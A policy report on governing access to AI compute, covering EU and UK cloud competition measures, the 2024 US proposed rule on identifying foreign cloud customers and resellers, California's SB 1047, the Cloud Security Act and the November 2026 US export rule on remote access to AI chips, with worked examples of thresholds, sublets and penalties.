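On 30 November, CNA reported that the Commission was set to confirm the designations within weeks. The two companies would then have six months to comply. Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* puts the maximum fine at 10% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act already limits how companies can favour their own services and requires data portability and interoperability. CNA's sources also expect new conditions for the two clouds but wouldn't describe them. None of the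 duties reported so far would require AWS to supply GPUs to everyone or to let customers resell them. The limits on self-preference are closest to Ramzanali's access rule, but it is unclear whether they would cover the allocation of scarce chips.

Britain has relied on voluntary promises. In July 2025, an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that AWS and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the UK market and that customers very rarely switched. Steptoe's *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments To Address Cloud Market* (2026) explains that the group imposed no remedies itself. The group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set binding rules for them.

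The CMA's board decided in March 2026 not to open those investigations for the time being. AWS and Microsoft had agreed to reduce egress fees and improve interoperability, and the board planned to review their progress after six months, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions Around Use* (2026). Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026) reports that the decision prompted debate about whether the CMA was doing enough. The CMA did investigate Microsoft's business software, which rival cloud providers say costs more to run on their machines. Its *Proposed decision* (Competition and Markets Authority, 2026), published in October, would give Microsoft strategic market status for that software but not for its cloud.

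| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it compel supply? | Does it permit resale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman's access rule | Proposal | Yes, with limited exceptions | Not addressed |
| Ramzanali's bill | Proposal | Yes, for similarly situated customers | Not addressed, and may deter sublets |
| EU Data Act switching rules | In force, with switching charges ending in January 2027 | No | No |
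| EU Digital Markets Act | Decision on AWS and Azure pending | Not among the reported duties | Not among the reported duties |
| UK cloud commitments | Voluntary | No | No |

### When a provider should be able to refuse

An access obligation could force a provider to supply a customer it has good reason to distrust, and a provider can't screen customers effectively unless it may refuse them. Narechania and Sitaraman see value in such checks and suggest that making cloud providers liable for what their customers do could push them to screen users, although they accept that this might keep some newcomers out.

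Ramzanali's explanation of his bill limits the access duty to customers seeking "lawful and reasonable use", but the sample text omits this phrase. A provider that turned away a suspicious developer would therefore have to argue that the developer wasn't similarly situated to its other customers. The provider would be tempted to accept the developer despite its doubts, because the bill lets an injured customer sue for three times its losses. If a developer proved that a refusal had cost it $10 million, the provider would owe $30 million, whereas renting out 3,250 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour each brings in only $14 million.

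The bill leaves other laws in force, so providers could still refuse customers barred by sanctions or export controls. It would also finalize a proposed federal rule on verifying foreign cloud customers, but without that rule's requirement to report large training runs. Providers would therefore have firmer grounds for refusing customers because of who they are than because of what they plan to do.

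An access law that took oversight seriously would let a provider refuse or suspend service if:

- another law or a government order forbids the sale
- the customer won't prove its identity, disclose its owners or, if it is a reseller, name the end users
- the customer wants a very large block and won't declare its purpose, or its use of the machines contradicts its declaration
- the customer can't show that it has given a legally required notice of a training run
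- the customer can't pay, or endangers the machines or other users

Most utilities would recognise the first and last of these. The others are more open to abuse, because a cloud provider that owns an AI developer could call a rival suspicious to delay its next model. The law should therefore require the provider to give written reasons, allow a quick appeal to a regulator, and obtain the same declarations from its own developer. A provider that followed this procedure in good faith should also be protected from triple damages.

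Letting providers pause service while a regulator investigates would make sense. Pausing 3,250 H100s for five days takes away 390,000 GPU-hours, worth $780,000 at $2 an hour. If the pause turned out to be a mistake, the provider could make up for it by adding the lost days to the end of the reservation. Mistakenly letting a training run continue is harder to correct, because the developer keeps the trained model.

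Separating cloud providers from AI developers would make it safer to let providers decide which customers to refuse. An independent provider would gain nothing by holding back one developer to benefit another, unless it had some other tie to the favoured company. It would have a commercial incentive to accept too many customers, so the regulator could focus more on careless approvals than on unfair refusals.

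The bill's limit on using customer data would also need an exception. Ramzanali wants to stop providers from studying their customers' usage to copy successful products, but a broad reading of the clause could also stop them from using power draw and network traffic to check whether a customer's declaration was true. Providers would also have to publish their refusal policies. These could reasonably state the general grounds for refusal, but listing the exact patterns that trigger a check would help customers avoid one.

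### What separation would do to the records

When a company trains a model in its own data centres, there is no sale and so no invoice, and an overseer has to rely on the company's own account of the run. If separation made the developer rent those machines from an independent cloud company, both companies would have records of the run, and an investigator could compare them.

Suppose a developer reports training a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but its cloud provider billed it for 70 million H100-hours over the same period. At 40% utilisation, those hours are enough for about 10²⁶ operations. The developer may have spent the rest on experiments or on serving users, but an investigator would know to ask. Making this comparison would require someone to collect the invoices, which Ramzanali's bill doesn't require.

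Under the bill, the provider would probably know less about the purpose of a training run. In an integrated company, the managers who assign the chips can ask the research team what it is building. The bill would prohibit shared staff, so an independent provider would have only the usage data it normally collects. The developer would still know the purpose and would still have to file any reports that European or Californian law requires. An overseer could recover some of the lost information by requiring developers to declare the purpose of a large block of compute when they rent it, and by giving the provider a copy of the declaration.

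Separation would also not cover developers that own their machines. Ramzanali excludes private clouds, in which a company computes only for itself, and acknowledges that this leaves companies such as Meta integrated. Other companies could use the exclusion to get around the rule. If Alphabet had to split, for example, it might leave its best AI data centres with the Gemini developers and sell Google Cloud with the rest. Gemini's largest training runs would then stay in-house, and there would be no outside record of them.

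The biggest developers are the most likely to take this route, because they train almost continuously and can afford their own data centres. They are also the developers an overseer most needs to monitor. A rule that required the owner of any very large cluster to keep the usage records that a cloud provider keeps for billing would cover them without the need to break up the cloud companies.

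## A proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers through resellers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers whose deals could lead to training AI models useful for hacking. The department never finalised the rule, but the text is still a useful template because it sets out specific duties for both providers and resellers.

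The original concern was ordinary hacking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the notice that set out the proposal, describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack American targets and quickly move to other servers. If they rent through a foreign reseller that doesn't track identities, investigators can't get their names from the American provider.

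The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 (Rapa and Evans, 2024, *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*). The order required Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, added the duties concerning foreign resellers and the requirement to report AI training.

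### What a provider would have had to find out

The proposal covered any US person or company that offers infrastructure as a service. Each would have needed a written "customer identification program". The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists what a provider had to obtain from a foreign customer:

- its name, including every name a business trades under
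- its address, and the places from which it would use the service
- for a company, where it is incorporated and who its beneficial owners are
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the network addresses used to reach the account, with dates and times

The provider then had to check the information, through documents or other means, until it could form a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. It had to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

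The proposed rule defined a beneficial owner as anyone who held at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. This would have caught a simple shell company, which SF Compute's published list of questions might not. But if five foreign investors each held 20% of a Delaware company and left an American to run it, the company might have had no foreign beneficial owner. That would depend on how Commerce defined substantial control, which it was still asking for comments on.

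### One sale through the rule

The training reports covered models that met technical conditions Commerce planned to publish later. Suppose it had set the line at 10²⁶ operations, the figure Executive Order 14110 used for developers' own reports. An American cloud rents 32,500 H100s for 90 days to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a developer in Brazil. That is enough for a run of about 10²⁶ operations. The sale would have gone as follows:

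1. The cloud verifies the reseller and its owners. It also makes sure that the reseller has an identification programme of its own, and notifies Commerce before supplying it.
2. The reseller verifies the developer and its owners, and keeps the records.
3. If the reseller knows that the deal could result in a covered model, it sends the cloud a report within 15 days.
4. The cloud files that report with Commerce within 30 days of the deal.
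5. Every year, the cloud certifies both identification programmes to Commerce. It also lists its foreign resellers and states how many foreign accounts remain unverified.

The cloud provider learns the developer's name only through the training report. If the developer had rented 3,250 chips instead, enough for 10²⁵ operations, no report would have been due, and an American investigator would have had to get the name from the reseller in Singapore. On a US gas pipeline, by contrast, the new user signs a contract directly with the pipeline company.

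A developer could also have rented 3,250 chips from each of ten resellers. Each reseller would have correctly verified the developer's identity but seen only a purchase well below the threshold. The annual certifications would not have revealed that the purchase was split, because they give the number of customers but not their names.

The deadlines would have worked best for capacity reserved in advance. If the developer signed on 1 June and started training the same day, Commerce might not have heard until 1 July, a third of the way through the run. If it signed in June for machines starting in September, Commerce would have had about two months' warning.

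Commerce could have asked for more information after receiving a report, but the developer wouldn't have needed Commerce's permission to train. The proposal would have let Commerce restrict the accounts of foreign persons who used American clouds for malicious cyber activity, or of customers in countries where this was common. However, providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, twice the length of the training run in the example.

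### If the reseller failed

The proposal had separate procedures for failed identity checks and missing training reports. If a cloud provider received evidence that its reseller wasn't running a proper identification programme, it had to take steps to close the reseller's account. It had to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller hadn't fixed the problem.

If the reseller failed to report a training run, the cloud provider would first have had to ask for an explanation and evidence of compliance. If the reseller still didn't comply, the provider would have had to suspend service until it received adequate assurances. Suspension would also have cut off the reseller's other customers, most of whom would have done nothing wrong.

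A cloud provider that ignored these duties would have faced a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At $2 per GPU-hour, the sale in the example is worth $140 million, so the maximum penalty would have been $280 million. Wilful violations could have led to a criminal fine of $1 million or, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

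It is less clear how a cloud provider would have discovered that a reseller was careless. The proposal didn't require providers to audit resellers, and a reseller was unlikely to volunteer evidence against itself. But Commerce's definition of "knowledge" included deliberately avoiding the facts, so a provider couldn't safely ignore obvious warning signs.

### Who fell outside

The proposal exempted accounts whose customer and beneficial owners were all US persons, so an American developer could have trained a model of any size on rented machines without appearing in a report. The definition of a US person also included "any person located in the United States", so a foreign citizen who rented servers while visiting the country would apparently have qualified.

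The proposed rule also did not cover a cloud provider training its own models. It required a report only for transactions by, for or on behalf of a foreign person, and Google training Gemini in its own data centres involves no such transaction.

Under the proposed rule, foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies didn't count as US providers. Several companies had asked for this exclusion, arguing that the 2021 order concerned American services, not those of foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary that resold its parent's machines might still have counted as a foreign reseller, but one that ran its own data centre abroad could have been outside the rule. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 is aimed at overseas data centres.

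The proposed rule did cover sublets. An American company that rented out 3,250 spare H100s would itself have been offering infrastructure as a service, so it would have had to run an identification programme and verify a foreign subtenant's identity. Commerce proposed to let US resellers adopt the original provider's programme by agreement instead of designing their own.

The proposal also covered models trained for a client, a case that Amazon's resale terms leave unclear. In one example, an American company trains a model for a foreign client in a data centre owned by a third company. The American company would have to report the training, even though the client never rents a machine. Another example covers an American company that invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits.

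### Objections and Commerce's answers

Commerce had asked for comments on an early outline in September 2021, before AI training was part of the plan, and received 21. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, most of those who commented on cost expected it to be substantial and wanted it weighed against the benefits. Commerce replied that providers could tailor their programmes to their size and risks, and that many already collected most of the information. It also dropped the idea of requiring national identification numbers.

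Commerce was very unsure how many resellers the rule would cover. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. It got the lower figure by assuming there were no domestic resellers, and the upper one by adding all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in a census count, although it thought most of them didn't resell cloud services.

Some commenters raised concerns about European and Californian privacy law. Commerce answered that those laws either didn't protect the information it wanted or allowed exceptions for this kind of collection. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, made the more difficult objection that a provider would probably have to collect and keep information on every customer, including Americans, to find out which ones are foreign. This seems right, because Commerce explained that programmes would need to collect the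 minimum data from all prospective customers, even though the rule's text required the full list of data only from foreign customers.

i2Coalition also complained that the proposal had no safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would protect a provider from penalties. Commerce had offered something weaker. A provider with a good programme for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but approval was at Commerce's discretion and the training reports would still have been due.

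Other commenters warned that the threat of restrictions on foreign accounts would drive customers to clouds based abroad. Commerce said it would consider the competitive harm before imposing any restrictions. Many customers would have stayed because the three largest clouds are American, but a customer looking for secrecy needs only one foreign provider with enough chips.

Some doubted that identity checks would work at all, because skilled hackers know how to avoid them. This objection is weaker for AI developers than for hackers. A hacker can rent one cheap server with a stolen card and abandon it the next day. The developer in the example needs $140 million and the same machines for three months, which gives a provider far more to check.

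The training reports also had to describe any serious security breaches in the previous four years and how the developer protected its trained model. A provider can count chips and hours, but it can't observe these facts, so it would have had to trust the developer's answers.

The proposal covered any deal that "could result" in a covered model. Read literally, that wording included a deal to rent 32,500 H100s to a foreign customer for 90 days, whatever the customer planned to do with them. A provider could therefore have decided what to report by size alone, without trying to tell training from other work. Commerce would have received reports about companies that were only running models for users, but very few customers rent that many chips.

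### California's alternative

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put similar duties on operators of large computing clusters. It defined a cluster as machines on a fast network with a combined peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A "covered model" initially meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train.

| | Commerce's 2024 proposal | SB 1047 |
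|---|---|---|
| Customers to identify | Foreign customers, and US companies with foreign beneficial owners | Any customer using enough compute for a covered model |
| Purpose | Provider reports a possible covered run if it has "knowledge" of one | Operator assesses whether the customer intends to train a covered model |
| Resellers | US resellers count as providers, and foreign resellers need their own programmes | No separate duties |
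| Records | Kept for two years after the account closes or was last used | Kept for seven years |
| What the government receives | Training reports and annual certifications | Records, if the Attorney General asks |
| Stopping a run | Possible suspension of a reseller that breaks the rules | Operator must be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly |

SB 1047 was better designed for overseeing AI in two respects. It covered American customers, who run many of the largest training runs, and it required operators to consider a customer's purpose before the work began. But it had nothing like Commerce's rules for resellers. If a dealer had rented a large block of compute and sublet it, the operator would have identified the dealer, and the dealer probably wouldn't have counted as operating a cluster.

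The definition of a cluster was also too narrow. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or about half as many in an 8-bit format. The 32,500 H100s in the earlier example would fall below it in either format. Newsom mainly objected to regulating models by their size and cost, and SB 53 later left out the cluster duties.

### What survived the revocation

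When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers lost their basis.

Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, is still in force. In March 2026, a presidential notice extended the national emergency that supports it for another year. Commerce could therefore require identity checks on foreign customers and treat US resellers as providers. The order also mentions foreign "sub-lessees", which might support some rules for foreign resellers, but a new executive order would be a safer basis for them.

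Commerce shows little sign of finishing the cloud rule. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), a summary of the department's regulatory agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not list it, even among withdrawn rules. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission isn't conclusive. But it includes several other rules on information technology and services, including one on data centres, so the cloud rule would have fitted there.

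The government has instead turned to export controls. The remote-access rule of November 2026 can apply to services sold through intermediaries, so Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises that suppliers may need to know more about their customers' customers.

### The Cloud Security Act

Some members of Congress have tried to revive parts of the 2024 proposal. In January 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, drafted a bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), that would have given Commerce 180 days to make providers verify their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to alert intelligence agencies if a customer was linked to a "specified foreign entity", a term from tax law that includes companies controlled from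 China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer announced in June with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, is much weaker. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), US law generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. The bill would create an exception allowing them to voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

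In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, says it will "require" cloud platforms to protect national security by verifying their users' identities. That description fits the January draft better than the June bill, whose official title mentions only exceptions for notifying the government.

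Removing a legal obstacle is worthwhile. The same disclosure law might have conflicted with the 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to send customers' names and payment details to Commerce, because a department can't override an act of Congress by regulation. But permission to report is of limited use if a provider doesn't know who its end users are. In the earlier example, the American cloud provider could report the reseller in Singapore but might not know about the developer in Brazil.

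Providers also have reasons not to report, such as the risk of losing a large customer. AWS would break its own promise on disclosure if it volunteered a customer's content, even if Congress had made the report legal. A report limited to account details might not break that promise.

Gottheimer introduced the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 30 June as H.R. 9546, and the House referred it to the Judiciary Committee, according to the bill's official record. There is no sign that the committee has acted on it since. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

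## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

US export controls have long limited who may buy advanced AI chips. Since 19 November 2026 they have also limited who may rent them in data centres outside the United States. A company that supplies or runs such a data centre needs a licence if it knows that companies from China or certain other countries get more than a set amount of computing power there. The limit also applies to access through an intermediary, so a customer who lawfully reserves machines and then sublets them can create a licence requirement for the data centre.

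### Renting chips that a company couldn't buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of AI chips to China in the early 2020s. In October 2023 it also restricted shipments to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by having H100s delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia.

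It could apparently still rent H100s from someone else's data centre in Malaysia. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this guidance as widely cited. National Law Review (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably served Chinese renters and smugglers may have moved others to China, but import figures can't distinguish between the two.

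The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with limits that varied by country group. It would also have controlled exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

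That May, BIS also warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag", a sign the supplier should investigate, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The danger BIS named was that the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so the warning gave companies little reason to think that ordinary commercial rentals needed a licence.

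### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the best-known example of these concerns. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between the company's founding in 2023 and November 2025. If each GPU and its share of the server cost an illustrative $40,000, that would be about 115,000 GPUs.

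US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible export violations. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive goods under US export controls. BIS will normally refuse those licences.

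The official finding is that the seven companies were acting contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS cited the risk that advanced chips could reach unauthorised users. The listing doesn't prove the further allegation that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, as Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. Another of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. Alibaba, which owns Apex, called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

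Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal well before November 2026. If Chinese companies had rented them in Malaysia, the legal position would have been much less clear. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review its compliance and make an inventory of its GPUs. An inventory could show whether the chips are still where they should be, but an investigator would need usage records to find out who had been renting them.

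Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing will have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to get Nvidia chips, because BIS left out a designation that extends the listing to foreign-made goods. Nvidia's chips mostly come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already applies US controls to advanced AI chips wherever they are made. This seems right for advanced chips, though less powerful ones may escape the controls. But the Entity List restricts what others may send to Megaspeed and doesn't directly stop it from renting out machines it already has, which is the activity the remote-access rule targets.

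### What requires a licence

BIS published the rule on 19 November as an "interim final rule", so it took effect at once while the public could still comment. Its main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that these items are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, covered companies with access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP".

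Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules, and aggregate TPP is the sum across a group of chips. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS decides applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. It can also notify an individual company that a particular shipment needs a licence.

Law firms differ on which companies the rule covers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes any company located in a restricted country, headquartered there, or owned or controlled from there. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) includes only companies that are headquartered there or whose ultimate parent is. The rule's wording, as quoted by National Law Review, supports A&O Shearman's reading. The ownership test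 that Jones Day describes appears in a separate note about the checks a data centre should make on its customers.

The restricted countries are Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

A Dutch company with an office in Shanghai is therefore not a covered company, but a Dutch subsidiary of a Shanghai company is. A Singapore start-up owned by six unrelated Chinese investors, each with 15%, may have no Chinese parent, so renting to it might not need a licence, but the data centre's checks should still reveal who owns it. BIS added the ownership check to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

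The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. It restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and National Law Review points out that chips in a US data centre have not been exported. A Shanghai company could rent 3,250 H100s in Virginia without triggering this licence requirement, although sanctions or other controls might still apply. The 2024 proposal would have required the American provider to identify that customer.

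Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's machines between sites. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if they are linked only digitally. The rule is less clear about a company that rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators and coordinates them itself.

The rule makes an exception for data centres that provide computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must do nothing else and must not generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. This exception will be hard to police, because a social media company could rank videos by day and train a language model on the same GPUs at night. Unless usage data revealed the change, the operator would have to rely on the customer's word.

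### How much training the threshold allows

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format used. For an H100 in a 16-bit format, that gives

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

In an 8-bit format the speed doubles but the number of bits halves, so the TPP stays the same. To exceed 12 million TPP, a data centre must provide 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

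At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform the following number of operations in 90 days (2,160 hours):

758 × 2,160 × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rental would cost about $3.3 million. With newer chips, the US threshold equals 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

| Rule | Threshold | H100s needed | Training compute in 90 days |
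|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | 12 million TPP | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded), yearly allowance per buyer without a licence | 26.9 million TPP | About 1,700 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3,250 | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,500 | 10²⁶ FLOP |

A US government notice, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, described the Diffusion Rule's allowance as well below what the most advanced models required. The remote-access rule's threshold is less than half that allowance. This is too low to single out frontier training, but BIS may also want to limit smaller experiments and the running of finished models, which the rule covers too.

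The new US threshold measures the computing power available at one time, while the European and Californian thresholds count a model's total training operations. A Chinese company could therefore rent 750 H100s indefinitely without exceeding the US threshold. Those chips could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in two years, and a model trained on them would pass the European threshold after about 13 months. The US rule doesn't prevent this, though few developers would want to wait so long for one model.

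Whether an operator needs a licence also depends on whether BIS counts each customer separately. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre. Together they have nearly 16 million TPP, but none comes close to the threshold alone. WilmerHale describes a calculation that counts the access of covered companies in general, which would require a licence here. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to access for "a" company, which suggests that each customer is counted separately. An operator with many small Chinese customers should ask BIS before relying on Katten's wording.

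### What suppliers and operators must find out

Shortly before the Megaspeed listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked whether Nvidia had known its client, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. The new rule requires a chip supplier to learn about its client's customers as well as its client. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule.

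Before a sale, BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks and to keep it in case BIS asks for it. Those checks should establish whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale.

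This is a strong incentive because the data centre needs the chips. Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud provider would have had to police its foreign resellers, and it could have lost their business by asking too many questions. A data centre can't switch suppliers as easily, because the same rule applies to every seller of Nvidia chips.

The checks are still only as reliable as the data centre's records. BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about those records, but the law firms' summaries don't describe any duty to audit them. If an operator verified its direct customers but never asked whether they resold capacity, its records could look complete while omitting the end users.

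The duties continue after the chips arrive. A supplier whose sale needs no licence must tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's approval. A second National Law Review (2026) article explains that the owner or operator must get that approval, even for chips it installed long ago. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the hardware within the country. American cloud companies get no exemption for their overseas data centres.

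Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. They must have the licence by then, so an operator that has applied could still have to stop serving a customer if BIS is slow to decide. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift or define "significant", although BIS seems to regard 12 million TPP as significant.

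### When a permitted customer resells

Suppose an operator in Japan rents 4,000 H100s to a Dutch developer for a year. The operator verifies the developer, which has no Chinese owners, and no licence is needed. Five months later, the developer needs only 750 chips and sublets the other 3,250 to a company headquartered in Shanghai. Those 3,250 chips provide about 51 million TPP, more than four times the threshold.

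The Shanghai company now has indirect access through an intermediary, which the rule covers. Four companies are involved, and they differ in what they know and in what the rule requires of them:

| Company | What it knows or must find out | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | Must learn about the operator's customer checks before selling | Only if it knew at the time of sale that a covered company would get this access |
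| Japanese operator | Must check its customers and their owners | Yes, if it knows about the sublet or that one is highly probable |
| Dutch developer | Knows the Shanghai company because it signed the sublet | Unclear, because it doesn't possess the hardware |
| Shanghai company | Knows where its own headquarters are | Probably not, because the duty falls on those who supply or control the hardware |

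The supplier is fairly safe if it asked the right questions before the sale and had no reason to expect the sublet. It would have to ask again before selling the operator more chips, and by then the sublet might be in the operator's records.

The operator has more to worry about because, according to WilmerHale, the licence requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. If the Dutch developer concealed the sublet well, the operator could argue that it didn't know. That argument would be much weaker if the operator had seen thousands of logins from Shanghai and asked no questions. A cautious operator would ban subletting without its consent and require customers to name their end users.

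The Dutch developer is the only company in the chain certain to know about both the sublet and the reserved block, yet its legal position is the least clear. It might count as "responsible for" the machines because it controls the logins. General export rules against causing or helping someone else to commit a violation might also apply. BIS should say plainly that anyone who resells access to a covered company needs a licence, so that the duty falls on the company with the best information.

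The penalties could be large. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials as the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transaction. If the sublet lasted 90 days at $2 per GPU-hour, the rent would be $14 million and the maximum penalty would be $28 million. If BIS counted the value of the chips instead, at an illustrative $40,000 each, the maximum would be $260 million.

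If the developer transferred the machines instead, the operator would learn from its usual identity checks on the Shanghai company that a licence was needed. After a sale through a marketplace such as SF Compute, the operator would have to get this information from the marketplace.

The new rule also covers the developer if it keeps the machines and trains a model commissioned by the Shanghai company. Katten writes that the rule "looks through the direct customer" to cover customers that train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries.

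The words "or provide" could cover ordinary business. If the developer runs a chatbot on 4,000 H100s in Japan and a Chinese retailer subscribes to it, the developer is arguably providing a model to a covered company, though the retailer's questions might use only two of those chips. This kind of sale would fall well below the threshold if only the computing power serving the retailer counted, but counting the whole cluster would mean the sale needed a licence, which seems excessive.

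### Chips sent to five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips' intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion too high in these countries, and the government can add other countries to the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions between approved companies.

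Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Each report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

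These reports would help BIS learn how much computing power is in each country and which company received it, but they don't show who rents the machines afterwards. If Microsoft rented 3,250 of its Malaysian H100s to a company from Shanghai, the shipment exemption wouldn't apply to the rental, and Microsoft would need a licence under the remote-access provision.

### Selling to China with conditions on remote use

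BIS had relaxed its policy on direct sales in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for China and Macau with a case-by-case review. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, and chips of similar or lower performance.

A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy 1,000 H200s with a licence, while a data centre in Japan needs a licence to rent the same number to that company. BIS can attach conditions in both cases, so the two policies are less contradictory than they look. The January rule requires the Chinese buyer to have export compliance procedures, including customer screening, and requires a third party in the United States to test the chips.

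It also has conditions for buyers that intend to rent the chips out. According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the exporter must give BIS a list of any intended remote users that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Under the November rule, BIS doesn't routinely receive such a list when a rental needs no licence.

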